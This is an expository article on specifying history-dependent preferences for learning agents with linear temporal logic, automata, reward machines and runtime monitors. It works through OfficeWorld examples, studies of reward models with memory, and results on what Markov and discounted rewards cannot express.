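# Specifying history-dependent human preferences with temporal logic, automata and runtime monitors

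## What are temporal logic, automata and reward machines?

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating what should happen over time, for example that one event comes before another or that some event never happens. An automaton is an abstract machine that reads a sequence of events one at a time and summarizes what it has read so far in one of finitely many states. A reward machine is an automaton that outputs rewards as it moves between states. Researchers use these tools to tell a learning agent what people want when that depends on more than the end result.

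Suppose an office robot has to clear old papers off a desk. In one run it asks the owner, who says yes, and then shreds the papers. In another it shreds them first and asks afterwards, and the owner, who happened not to need them, says yes. Both runs end in the same state, but most owners would prefer the one in which the robot asked first. This preference is history-dependent, or non-Markovian, because it depends on the sequence of past events and not only on the current state and action. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, mention two more serious cases: the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, where operators must carry out the steps in a fixed sequence, and legal procedures that require documents in a particular order.

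### States, rewards and traces

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual model, the Markov decision process, as follows. The world is always in one of a set of states. When the agent picks an action, the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action. The agent then receives a Markov reward *r(s, a, s′)*, a number computed from the old state, the action and the new state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent's goal is a policy that earns as much reward as possible on average.

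Later rewards usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 on the first move and as 0.9³, or 0.729, on the fourth.

A Markov reward cannot depend on anything the state leaves out. If the robot's state covers only the desk, the bin and its own position, then shredding with permission and shredding without it are the same transition and must earn the same reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should make coffee when somebody has ordered it. If the state omits the order, the robot may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often orders come and how much effort it takes to make. Adding a variable for "ordered and not yet served" makes the reward Markov again. Whether a reward counts as history-dependent therefore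 depends partly on how the designer described the state. Temporal logic and automata provide a systematic way to find the extra variable.

Temporal logic, automata and reward machines all use propositions, which are named events or conditions that are true or false at each step. The standard teaching example is OfficeWorld, a small simulated office from the paper that introduced reward machines, *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018). The agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid. It picks up coffee or mail by stepping on certain squares, delivers what it carries by stepping on the office square, and breaks a decoration by stepping on one. There are eight propositions, one each for coffee, mail, the office, decorations and the four marked places A to D.

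The labelling function is the detector that turns each move into the set of propositions true at that step. Applied along a whole run, it produces a trace. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, work one out on a grid 12 squares wide and 9 high. The agent starts on square (4,6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3,6), steps back to (4,6), and goes down twice, through (4,5), to the office at (4,4). The trace is

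{ }, {coffee}, { }, { }, {office}.

Only the named events remain, without the squares, so a person can write down a preference without describing the floor plan. But nobody can state a preference about spilled coffee until someone adds a proposition for spills and a detector for them.

### Linear temporal logic

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed temporal logic as a way to check computer programs, in particular programs such as operating systems that ought never to halt. He used two temporal operators, F for "it will be that" and G for "henceforth always". With them he could write G(request → F grant): whenever a request arrives, the system grants it sooner or later. Linear temporal logic (LTL) in its present form adds "next" and "until". Its formulas combine propositions with "not", "and" and these operators, and each formula is true or false at each step *i* of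 a trace:

- A proposition is true at step *i* if the label of step *i* contains it.
- X φ ("next φ") is true at *i* if φ is true at step *i* + 1.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true at *i* if ψ is true at some step *j*, either *i* itself or later, and φ is true at every step from *i* up to but not including *j*.
- F φ ("eventually φ") is short for "true U φ": φ is true now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always φ") is short for "not F not φ": φ is true now and at every later step.

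A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. The desk owner's wish becomes (not shred) U permission. The run in which the question comes first satisfies this formula and the other run does not, although both end the same way. The definition also settles cases that the English leaves open. A run in which the owner never gives permission violates the formula even if the robot touches nothing, because "until" requires its second part to eventually become true. An owner who would accept that run needs the weaker formula ((not shred) U permission) or G(not shred).

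The next table evaluates some short formulas at each step of the coffee trace.

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | { } | {coffee} | { } | { } | {office} |
| X coffee | true | false | false | false | false |
| F coffee | true | true | false | false | false |
| F office | true | true | true | true | true |
| G(not coffee) | false | false | true | true | true |
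| G(not decoration) | true | true | true | true | true |

F coffee is still true at step 1, when the coffee arrives, because the future includes the present, a convention already in Pnueli's paper. It is false from step 2 on, because these operators cover only the present and future, and the coffee arrived earlier.

Standard LTL interprets formulas over infinite traces. An errand ends, so much of the work on agents uses LTLf, the finite-trace version that De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) analysed in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. LTLf has the same grammar, but some formulas change meaning. X φ now requires that a next step exist, so at the last step both X coffee and X(not coffee) are false, which cannot happen on an infinite trace. On an infinite trace, G F office means that the robot is in the office infinitely often, and F G office means that from some point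 on it stays there for good. On a finite trace, De Giacomo and Vardi point out, each of these formulas is true exactly when the robot is in the office at the last step. Pnueli's request formula, G(ordered → F served), still requires that every order be served, now before the trace ends.

Some authors use only some of these operators. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that follow LTL instructions, leaves "next" out of its grammar. Because chance may affect each run, it measures how well a policy does on a formula by the probability that the resulting trace satisfies the formula.

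### From a formula to a reward machine

The OfficeWorld task is to fetch coffee, then go to the office, without breaking a decoration. As a formula it reads

F(coffee and F office) and G(not decoration).

The nesting sets the order by requiring coffee at some step and an office visit at that step or later. Without the nesting, the formula would be F coffee and F office, which also holds if the robot visits the office first and fetches the coffee afterwards. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) includes a game-world task of collecting wood and iron in any order and then using the factory. Its formula is F(wood and F factory) and F(iron and F factory), which leaves the order of wood and iron open because neither is nested inside the other.

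Many authors put an X in front of the inner F. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Formulas and Reward Machines* (2021) writes the delivery as F(coffee and X F office), and Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022), in *Skill Machines*, use the same form to send a simulated robot to a button and then to a cylinder while avoiding blue regions. The X makes the office visit come strictly after the coffee. In OfficeWorld no square is both coffee machine and office, so the formulas with and without the X agree. Neither forbids visiting the office before the coffee, so a person who minded that would have to add (not office) U coffee.

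To check the formula during a run, a program does not need to keep the whole trace. It needs only what remains to be done. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Formulas and Reward Machines* computes this by rewriting the formula after each label, a technique known as progression: once the label {coffee} has come in, F(coffee and X F office) shrinks to F office. For the full task only four situations can arise, and they are the states of the automaton:

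- **Start.** No coffee yet. A coffee label leads to "has coffee", a decoration label leads to "failed", and any other label changes nothing.
- **Has coffee.** An office label leads to "done", a decoration label leads to "failed", and any other label changes nothing.
- **Done.** The robot has delivered the coffee with every decoration whole.
- **Failed.** The robot has broken a decoration, and nothing it does later can repair that.

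An automaton of this kind only accepts or rejects. Camacho and colleagues turn a formula into a reward machine by first translating it into an automaton, which existing software can do, and then attaching rewards. Here the move from "has coffee" to "done" gives a reward of 1 and every other move gives 0.

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a reward machine as a finite set *U* of states, an initial state *u*₀, a set of terminal states at which the task ends, a transition function δᵤ, and a reward function δᵣ. The transition function maps the current machine state and the current label to the next machine state. In a simple reward machine, such as the one for coffee, δᵣ maps the machine state and the label to a number. In the general kind, δᵣ assigns each machine state a Markov reward function, which applies while the machine is in that state. Because it has finitely many states, a reward machine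 cannot keep an unlimited count of how often something has happened.

The successful run of Parac and colleagues goes through the machine like this:

| Move | Square | Label | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (initial position) | (4,6) | { } | start | |
| left | (3,6) | {coffee} | has coffee | 0 |
| right | (4,6) | { } | has coffee | 0 |
| down | (4,5) | { } | has coffee | 0 |
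| down | (4,4) | {office} | done | 1 |

On the trace { }, {coffee}, { }, {decoration}, {office}, the machine passes from "start" to "has coffee", stays there for a step, and moves to "failed" when the robot steps on the decoration. The robot still brings coffee to the office, so F(coffee and F office) is true of the trace, but G(not decoration) is false, and the total reward is 0. The machine stays in "failed" for the rest of the run in the 2018 design, whereas the episode ends there in the 2020 design.

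The translation involves design choices, even for a single transition. G(not decoration) covers the whole trace, so breaking a decoration on the way back from the office would falsify the formula. The machine gives its reward and stops at the office, so the two agree only if the trace ends there as well. To apply the rule on the way back, a designer would have to add a transition from "done" to "failed" and decide whether to withhold the reward until the robot is home. In the 2018 machine, the transition from "has coffee" to "done" requires only the office label, whereas the 2020 version also requires the absence of the decoration label. A robot that broke a decoration as it reached the office would therefore receive a reward of 1 from the 2018 machine and nothing from the 2020 version.

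Discounting adds a preference for speed that the formula does not contain. A delivery in four moves and a delivery in forty satisfy the formula equally, but with γ at 0.9 the first has a return of 0.729 and the second about 0.016. When moves can go wrong, discounting can favour a fast, risky route over a slow, safe one. A four-move route that succeeds four times in five has an expected return of 0.58, compared with 0.39 for a ten-move route that never fails. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore assume a deterministic environment, so that the policy with the highest reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

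*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes LTL as declarative, stating what should happen, and a reward machine as procedural, specifying how the agent earns reward along the way. The procedural form makes it easy to give different rewards for different histories. In Rens and Raskin's treasure hunt example, an agent that obtains a map, hires a guide, reaches the treasure and sells it to a jeweller receives rewards of 10, 25, 90 and 35 in turn. If it instead obtains the map and takes it straight to one jeweller and then to another, it receives 10, 60 and 0, because the second jeweller has nothing left to buy.

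### The product construction

In the successful run, the agent visits square (4,6) twice. It should go left to the coffee machine the first time and down towards the office the second time. A policy that depends only on the square has to treat both visits the same way.

The product construction solves this problem by pairing the environment's state with the machine's state, so the agent chooses its action based on both the square and the machine state. The same square can then have a different value in each machine state. With γ at 0.9, the value of ((4,6), has coffee) is 0.9, because the office is two moves away. The value of ((4,6), start) is 0.729, because the shortest errand from there takes four moves, and the value of ((4,6), failed) is 0.

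In general, if the world is in state *s*, the machine is in state *u* and the agent takes action *a*, the pair moves to (*s′*, *u′*) with the world's probability *p(s′ | s, a)*, where *u′* = δᵤ(*u*, *L(s, a, s′)*) and *L* is the labelling function. The machine is deterministic, so every other machine state has probability 0. The reward depends only on the current pair, the action and the next pair, so it is Markov, and standard training algorithms apply. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy over the pairs earns the same expected discounted reward in this enlarged process as in the original task. The enlarged process has more states, since 108 squares and four machine states make 432 pairs.

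The idea is older than reward machines. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove studied decision processes with history-dependent rewards and attached the rewards to formulas of a temporal logic about the past, with operators such as "previously" and "once". To reward an agent for achieving a goal immediately after a command, one gives the reward in states where "goal, and previously command" is true. Their algorithm split each state into several copies, one for each history that made a difference to later rewards. Their *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (1997) replaced the explicit list of copies with added true-or-false variables, such as "has coffee", which a program can update from the values at the previous step. In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues added a machine that the learning agent can inspect, so the agent can identify the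 errand's two stages and use experience from one while it learns the other.

The same automaton can also be used without rewards as a runtime monitor, a program that reads a trace as it unfolds and reports whether a specification is satisfied, violated or still undecided. For a coffee errand that ends at the office, the monitor would report "undecided" while the automaton is in "start" or "has coffee", "violated" as soon as a decoration breaks, and "satisfied" when the coffee is delivered.

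## Do human preferences depend on history, and why can an ordinary reward miss this?

Most people would share the desk owner's wish to be asked first. That does not settle how often memory matters when people judge what agents do. Most of the evidence comes from reward modelling, in which people judge recorded behaviour and a neural network learns a reward that accounts for their judgements. Typically a person watches two short clips, σ⁰ and σ¹, and picks the better one. The standard model assumes that every step has a Markov reward *r(s, a)*, that the person adds these rewards up with equal weight, and that

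P(σ¹ preferred) = exp(Σ *r* over σ¹) / [exp(Σ *r* over σ⁰) + exp(Σ *r* over σ¹)].

If people's opinion of a step depends on earlier steps that the state leaves out, this model should fit their answers badly and a model with memory should fit them better.

### Reward models with memory

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) replaces *r(s, a)* with *R(s, a, h)*, where *h* is a hidden state that the model updates at every step from its old value, the current state and the action. A reward machine works the same way, with the machine state in place of *h*. The paper's models used an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a few numbers forward between steps, and learned from each run's total score. In the first four of the five test tasks, the agent moves around a square and earns reward inside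 a treasure zone, but the state contains only its position.

| Task | Rule for the reward | What the model has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | The treasure costs 1 per step up to step 50 and pays 1 per step afterwards | The step count, up to 50 |
| Moving | The treasure zone slides left and right | Where the zone is and which way it is moving |
| Key | The treasure pays only after a visit to a key zone | Whether the agent has the key |
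| Charger | The treasure pays more the longer the agent has charged | The charge, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02 |
| Lunar Lander | The craft must spend 50 steps on the pad, then take off and hover | The number of steps on the pad, up to 50 |

On the Key task, the Markov model predicted the total score with a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for the LSTM model that did best overall. On nearly every measure, Early and colleagues had to swap at least 30 per cent of the labels before the LSTM model did as badly as the Markov model did with clean labels.

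However, a program rather than a person scored these runs, using the rules in the table, and Early and colleagues left human labels to future work. Their experiment shows that a memoryless model fails when the labels need memory, but not that human labels need it.

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) did use human labels, though they came from the authors themselves. They compared 100 to 1,000 pairs of clips per task, which took from under ten minutes to two hours. The reward model is a transformer, a network that can take in many steps at once. It computes a reward for each step from all the steps of the clip so far, then weights the steps by importance, since people may care more about a fall than about ordinary walking. The table gives the average scores of agents trained on each kind of learned reward, and of agents trained on the benchmark's own reward. Each row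 covers four tasks.

| Tasks | Markov reward model | LSTM reward model | Transformer reward model | Benchmark's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze: a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 | 58.79 |
| Locomotion: one-legged and two-legged robots move forward | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 | 84.37 |
| Manipulation: a robot arm lifts or moves an object | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 | 78.56 |

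These results are weaker evidence for history-dependent preferences than they first appear. The LSTM model also has memory, but it scores barely higher than the Markov model in the maze and lower with the robot arm. In locomotion, most of the transformer's lead comes from a single task, on which the Markov model scored 11.56 and the transformer 84.54. On the other three tasks, they average about 79 and 83 respectively. The transformer also did well when a program labelled the clips by adding up Markov rewards, so that the preferences did not depend on history. Kim and colleagues suggest that the transformer uses history to produce a reward that is easier to learn from. A higher score for the trained agent is therefore compatible with purely Markov preferences.

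Stronger evidence comes from a smaller demonstration in the same paper, in which Kim and colleagues used 300 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do two backflips in each jump. An agent with a Markov reward model failed to learn this. Whether a rotation is the first or the second depends on what has happened since take-off, so the preference is history-dependent, although the experimenters chose the trick because it needs memory.

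For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) later collected labels from crowd workers for 30 datasets totalling about 15 million steps, and filtered the labels twice to reduce noise. Agents trained on these labels performed competitively with agents trained on well-designed manual rewards. So labels from people who did not design the reward model can train capable agents, but we cannot tell from an agent's good performance whether the workers' judgements depended on history.

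### Concern for process, bias or inconsistency

A model with memory could predict people's labels better for several reasons. People may care about the process and stand by that on reflection, as the desk owner would. They may have a bias in judging, and would disown the label if somebody pointed the bias out. Or they may be inconsistent, and the model has found a pattern in when their answers shift.

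Psychologists have documented one such bias, the peak-end rule, in which people rate a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. For example, suppose one clip has five steps worth 2, 2, 8, 2 and 2 to the viewer, and another has five steps worth 4 each. A viewer who adds up the steps prefers the second clip, 20 to 16, but one who averages the peak and the last step prefers the first, 5 to 4. To predict the second viewer's ratings, a model has to store the highest value so far, which is the same kind of memory as storing whether the owner has said yes.

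For that reason, we cannot distinguish a bias from a concern for process by predicting better. Early and colleagues list both as uses for their method, along with moods that carry over from one event to the next. One of their examples is a holiday planner that learns from star ratings. If customers rate a holiday by its peak and its end, the planner can get more stars by spending the budget on one spectacular day and a good last evening. A footnote raises the question of whether an agent should serve the bias or correct for it, and leaves the answer to others. The answer matters a great deal for a specification, because a rule that somebody writes down and enforces ought to be one that people endorse.

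The order in which people see things can also affect their ratings, even when they don't care about the process. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), participants rated the first robot they saw 3.86 on average and the second 3.35. *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026), however, found that order had a negligible effect on which of two robot systems 32 participants preferred, with half meeting each system first.

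Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, studied when people step in to correct a robot's movements. Using 876 corrections by 120 people, they tested two accounts of the run-up to a correction. In one, the person sees the robot's behaviour get steadily worse until they intervene. In the other, inspired by the peak-end rule, the person sees it improve to a peak and then get worse. Comparisons between earlier and later moments of the run-up were good for forecasting when people would correct the robot. But the value their model assigns to each moment depends only on that moment's features, so the run-up is informative about what people value even if what they value is Markov.

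The main evidence for plain inconsistency comes from *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025). Ji and Chen reanalysed recordings of 50 people who had watched agents learn three video games and moved a continuous control between −1 and 1 to rate how well the agent was doing. Each score belongs to a clip of three consecutive images. The same person often gave very different scores to clips that were nearly identical but at least 100 steps apart. Ji and Chen think that standards drift, with people rewarding an agent early on for exploring at all and later expecting it to go for the goal.

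To correct for this, they compared scores only within windows of ten clips, about five seconds, and treated differences below 5 per cent of the scale as ties. With the 15 evaluators who had done best on cognitive tests, agents trained on these comparisons beat agents trained on the raw scores in all three games. With all 50 evaluators, the agents trained on comparisons did slightly worse in one game, a treasure hunt. Agents did well with either group when the preferences of each evaluator's reward model were combined by vote for every pair of clips. These results would be expected if scores contain drift and personal noise.

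The clips also allow another explanation, because three images do not show what the agent did before. A person who approves when the agent first searches a corner and disapproves when it searches that corner again will score two identical clips differently, even though their preference has not changed. To separate this from drift, an experimenter would have to show the same full history at different times in the session. Labels pooled from people who want different things will also appear inconsistent under any single reward function, with or without memory. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which trained reward models on the crowd labels of Yuan and colleagues, suggests that those labels may mix several preferences.

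Labels also depend on how the experimenter asks for them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a delivery game on a grid and then had them compare pairs of paths. Everybody learned the same Markov reward of −1 for each move, 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching the goal. The experimenters wanted to know whether people judge paths by summed reward or by regret, the future reward a path gives up compared with the best available play.

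Summed reward and regret can rank the same two paths differently. Suppose the goal is ten moves away. One path goes three moves towards it and earns −3. Another goes three moves in the wrong direction, picks up a coin and earns −2. The second path has the higher summed reward. But the first is now seven moves from the goal and can still finish with a total of 40, so its regret is 0. The second is thirteen moves away and can reach only 35, so its regret is 5.

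Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed 39 people the summed reward of each path and 43 people the regret, without telling them to use it. Another 42 people saw neither. Both displays moved people's choices significantly towards the quantity shown. Training ten people to judge by one quantity or the other also worked, at least in the game they had trained on. With nine people in each group, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" instead of which one they preferred also shifted choices towards summed reward. Asking about "better decision-making" did not shift choices significantly towards regret, perhaps because people without training already leaned that way.

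In the delivery game, the reward was Markov and people knew it, yet they did not choose as the standard formula predicts. A mismatch between that formula and human labels therefore does not prove that preferences depend on history, which matters when interpreting studies of reward models with memory. Judging by regret requires no memory, because the regret of a move depends only on the current state and the move. It may still look like a concern for process, since it assesses decisions rather than results. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that people judge text in a similar way, assessing an unfinished chain of reasoning by where they expect it to lead and by what the model could have written instead.

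A study could settle the matter by showing people pairs like the two desk runs, with the same events in a different order and the same final state, asking which they prefer, and then asking whether they stand by their choice. None of these studies did this. Legal procedure shows that people hold and endorse some history-dependent preferences, but we still don't know what share of ordinary judgements about agents depend on history.

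### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

The limits of Markov rewards can be established without any experiment on people. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and has to convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward function. The environment, including its states, is fixed. Alice can state her task in one of three ways:

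- **A set of acceptable policies.** Alice lists the deterministic policies she would accept. A reward expresses the task if all of these earn the same expected discounted reward from the start state and every other policy earns less.
- **An ordering of policies.** Alice ranks policies, for instance as great, good and bad, and may leave some pairs unranked. The expected rewards have to follow her ranking.
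- **An ordering of trajectories.** Alice ranks runs of *N* steps, each a sequence of states and actions. The discounted rewards of the runs have to follow her ranking.

Abel and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that for each of these there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward expresses. One example proves all three cases. It has two states, *s*₀ and *s*₁, and two actions, *a*₁ and *a*₂. Alice wants Bob to take a different action in each state, but does not mind which action he takes in which state. They compare the task to XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Taking turns, which is about the simplest case of fairness over time, has the same structure, because either person may go first today as long as the other goes first tomorrow.

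If Bob acts once in *s*₀ and then once in *s*₁, the discounted rewards are:

| Run | Does Alice want it? | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| *a*₁, then *a*₂ | yes | *r(s*₀*, a*₁*)* + γ *r(s*₁*, a*₂*)* |
| *a*₂, then *a*₁ | yes | *r(s*₀*, a*₂*)* + γ *r(s*₁*, a*₁*)* |
| *a*₁, then *a*₁ | no | *r(s*₀*, a*₁*)* + γ *r(s*₁*, a*₁*)* |
| *a*₂, then *a*₂ | no | *r(s*₀*, a*₂*)* + γ *r(s*₁*, a*₂*)* |

The rewards of the two wanted runs add up to the same four terms as those of the two unwanted runs. The two sums are therefore equal, so the wanted runs cannot both earn more than both unwanted ones. Changing the discount factor does not help, and Abel and colleagues add that changing the transition probabilities does not either.

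Their other examples are sets of acceptable policies. In a grid world where the state is the agent's position, Alice may want Bob to "always move the same direction". She accepts four policies, always left, always up, always right and always down, but no Markov reward ranks exactly these four above all others. In a simpler case, she wants Bob to take *a*₂ in *s*₀ and *a*₁ in *s*₁, but he never reaches *s*₁. The policy she wants therefore behaves the same as one that takes *a*₂ in both states, and earns the same reward.

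A computer can check whether a reward can express a given task. Given a set of acceptable policies, a program first computes how often each policy takes each action in each state, giving later visits less weight. A policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, so every requirement on the policies becomes a linear equation or inequality in the unknown rewards. The program requires all acceptable policies to earn the same, and every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state to earn less by a margin ε. It then maximises ε. If the largest possible ε is above zero, the program has found a suitable reward. Otherwise, none exists.

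Checking only the neighbours of the acceptable set is enough. One can turn any bad policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, improving the policy with every change. This path must pass through a neighbour of the acceptable set. The bad policy earns no more than that neighbour, which earns less than the acceptable policies.

The test takes polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, but the input includes Alice's list. OfficeWorld's 108 squares and four moves allow 4¹⁰⁸ deterministic policies, about 10⁶⁵, which is too many to rank in full. The test also assumes that rewards can be any number. If Alice may use only finitely many reward values, finding a suitable reward is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. She also has to know the environment, because Abel and colleagues show that a task can be expressible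 in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them.

To see how common inexpressible tasks are, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. More sets were expressible under a looser definition, which lets acceptable policies earn different amounts as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one. These results show that Theorem 4.1 is not limited to contrived cases. But they are weak evidence of how often people's wishes are inexpressible, because people do not choose their wishes at random from a list of policies.

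### What added memory can and cannot cure

The standard reply is that the problem lies in the state, not the reward, and that the designer should add the missing record of the past to the state, as Bacchus and colleagues did. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply. They answer that their question concerns an environment whose states are given, and that rewards over whole histories are hard to learn because the number of histories grows rapidly with their length. Both sides are right about their own question, but somebody with a preference to convey needs to know whether adding the record works, and the answer differs among the three examples.

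For the task of using each action once, one bit of memory is enough. The designer splits *s*₁ into two states, one for "used *a*₁ before" and one for "used *a*₂ before", and gives a reward of 1 for the action that Bob has not yet used. Both wanted runs now earn γ and both unwanted runs earn 0.

Suppose Bob should always move in the same direction, and he may start either to the left of some square or below it. If he enters the square from the left, he should continue right, so the reward for "right" there must be higher than the reward for "up". If he enters from below, he should continue up, so it must be lower. No reward that depends only on his current square and move can meet both requirements. A reward that also depends on the direction of his first move can, by penalizing every later move that differs from it. This takes a memory with five possible values, one for each of the four directions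 and one for "not moved yet". Bob then does best by going straight, wherever he starts.

This fixes the task if it is a wish about how Bob moves, which is how most people would understand it, but it does not single out Alice's four policies. A policy that goes right everywhere in Bob's actual row but would go up in rows he never enters is not one of the four, yet it produces the same run as "always right" and earns the same reward.

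The example with the unreachable state has only this difficulty, and adding memory does not solve it, because memory records what has happened and the two policies have identical pasts. A preference between such policies can still be reasonable. For example, two office robots might both ask before shredding papers, and their owner might always say yes. If the owner had said no, one robot would have left the papers alone and the other would have shredded them anyway. Most owners would want the first robot, but no reward can favour it if the owner never refuses. An LTL formula cannot favour it either, because the formula is evaluated on traces and the two robots produce the same ones. The designer can only change the environment, by having the owner refuse in some training runs, or inspect the policy directly. Once refusals occur, the second robot's behaviour will violate a rule against shredding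 without permission.

Some memory is sufficient for any preference about what actually happens in a run of limited length, because the state can include the whole history if necessary. But storing the whole history is useless in practice. With eight propositions, each step has 256 possible labels, so there are about a trillion possible five-step traces, and an agent that treated each as a separate situation would almost never meet the same one twice. The practical question is therefore which memory to add. The coffee errand, for example, needs only four machine states.

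An automaton makes explicit which parts of the past matter. Somebody has chosen the events, and each state has a meaning that a person can check, such as "has coffee". This is also true when a program infers the automaton from people's comparisons. Recurrent and transformer reward models learn implicitly which parts of the past help to predict the labels. They need no list of events, which helps when people recognize a good gymnastic routine but cannot define where one element ends and the next begins. It is harder to find out what such a model has stored about the past. Early and colleagues restricted their LSTM's memory to two numbers so that they could plot it, and on the Key task the plots show separate regions for runs with and without the key. Larger models have no such plot. When it rewards an agent, the transformer of Kim and colleagues also uses only a fixed number of recent steps,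 so a permission that the owner gave earlier has no effect on the reward.

Both the agent and the reward model need the memory. In the experiments of Early and colleagues, agents that received the correct history-dependent reward but saw only the ordinary state did poorly, because they could not tell whether they already had the key. Agents that also saw the LSTM's two numbers performed nearly as well as agents that saw the true hidden state, and did better on two of the five tasks. With an automaton, the product construction gives the agent this information.

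## Which histories can temporal logic and reward machines tell apart?

Existing software turns any LTLf formula into an automaton, but some automata keep track of things that LTLf cannot express. When traces never end, how rewards are added up also matters, and formulas can then express things that discounted rewards cannot.

### Even and odd

Automata theorists call a set of finite traces a language. A language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the traces in it. Every regular language can also be described by a regular expression, which combines single labels with "or", "followed by" and the star, meaning "repeated zero or more times". A language is star-free if it can be described with "not" in place of the star. For example, "no decoration ever breaks" is star-free, because it means "not (anything, followed by a broken decoration, followed by anything)".

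LTLf formulas define exactly the star-free languages, as De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi explain in *Regular Clocks for Temporal Task Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. Linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which adds regular expressions to LTLf, defines all the regular languages. LTL with both future operators and past operators, such as "previously", still defines only the star-free languages, a result for which *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) cites Kamp (1968) and McNaughton and Papert (1971).

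"The robot visits the charger an even number of times" is regular but not star-free. An automaton needs two states for it, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", switches at every visit, and accepts the trace if it ends in "even".

No LTLf formula can do the same. On traces where the robot is at the charger at every step, each formula has a fixed truth value once the trace is long enough, whereas "even" alternates with each added visit. A formula without temporal operators has the same truth value on all these traces, because it depends only on the first step. X φ is true on a trace of ten visits exactly if φ is true on a trace of nine, so if φ has a fixed truth value beyond some length, X φ has one too, starting one step later. The formula φ U ψ is true on a trace if ψ is true there, or if φ is true there and φ U ψ is true on the trace one step shorter. Once φ and ψ no longer change with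 length, φ U ψ is therefore always true, always false, or the same as on the trace one step shorter, so it stops changing too. Combining formulas that have stopped changing with "and" and "not" gives formulas that have also stopped changing.

LTLf can still count up to a fixed number. F(charger and X F charger) means "at least two visits", and longer formulas cover three or four. But LTLf cannot count in cycles, which some ordinary rules require. Suppose a pharmacist must check every second prescription that a robot fills and may check the others. Whether an unchecked prescription breaks this rule depends on whether its number is even, so no LTLf formula expresses the rule. If the pharmacist must not check the others, LTLf is enough, because a prescription then needs a check exactly when the previous one was not checked.

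In LDLf, one can write the cycle as a regular expression. One can also keep the count outside the formula. De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi add a clock, a separate automaton that selects the steps of the trace on which the specification is evaluated. A clock that ticks at every second step shortens {a}, {b}, {c}, {a}, {b}, {c} to {a}, {c}, {b}. With a clock that ticks at every second prescription, the pharmacist's rule is G checked. However, an automaton has to define this clock. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an LTLf formula with a clock also defined in LTLf still describes a star-free language.

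### Infinitely often

A household robot that never shuts down should keep returning to its charger. In LTL, this is G F charger, which means that at every step, there is a visit now or later. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite trace if the trace passes through a marked state infinitely often. It needs only two states for this formula, "at the charger" and "elsewhere". A reward machine can have the same two states and, as Toro Icarte and colleagues point out, can run forever if it has no terminal states.

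Discounting causes the difficulty. Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 for every step at the charger, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. One robot stays at the charger for 100 steps, then leaves and never comes back. Its return is just under 10. Another stays away for 100 steps and then remains at the charger forever. Only this second robot satisfies the formula, but its return is about 0.0003.

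No discounted reward can rank every run that satisfies G F charger above every run that violates it, as long as the rewards are bounded. If a satisfying run and a violating run swap everything that happens after step *n*, the first now violates the formula and the second satisfies it. But for large *n* their returns hardly change, since everything after step *n* is worth at most γⁿ/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. So if the first run had the higher return before the swap, it still does afterwards, when it violates the formula.

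The long-run average reward per step avoids this problem because no finite beginning affects it, but it doesn't match the formula exactly either. A robot that visits the charger at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on visits it infinitely often, but its average reward is 0. Still, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* reports a result by Le and colleagues (2024) that reward machines with finite memory can translate LTL objectives into average-reward problems.

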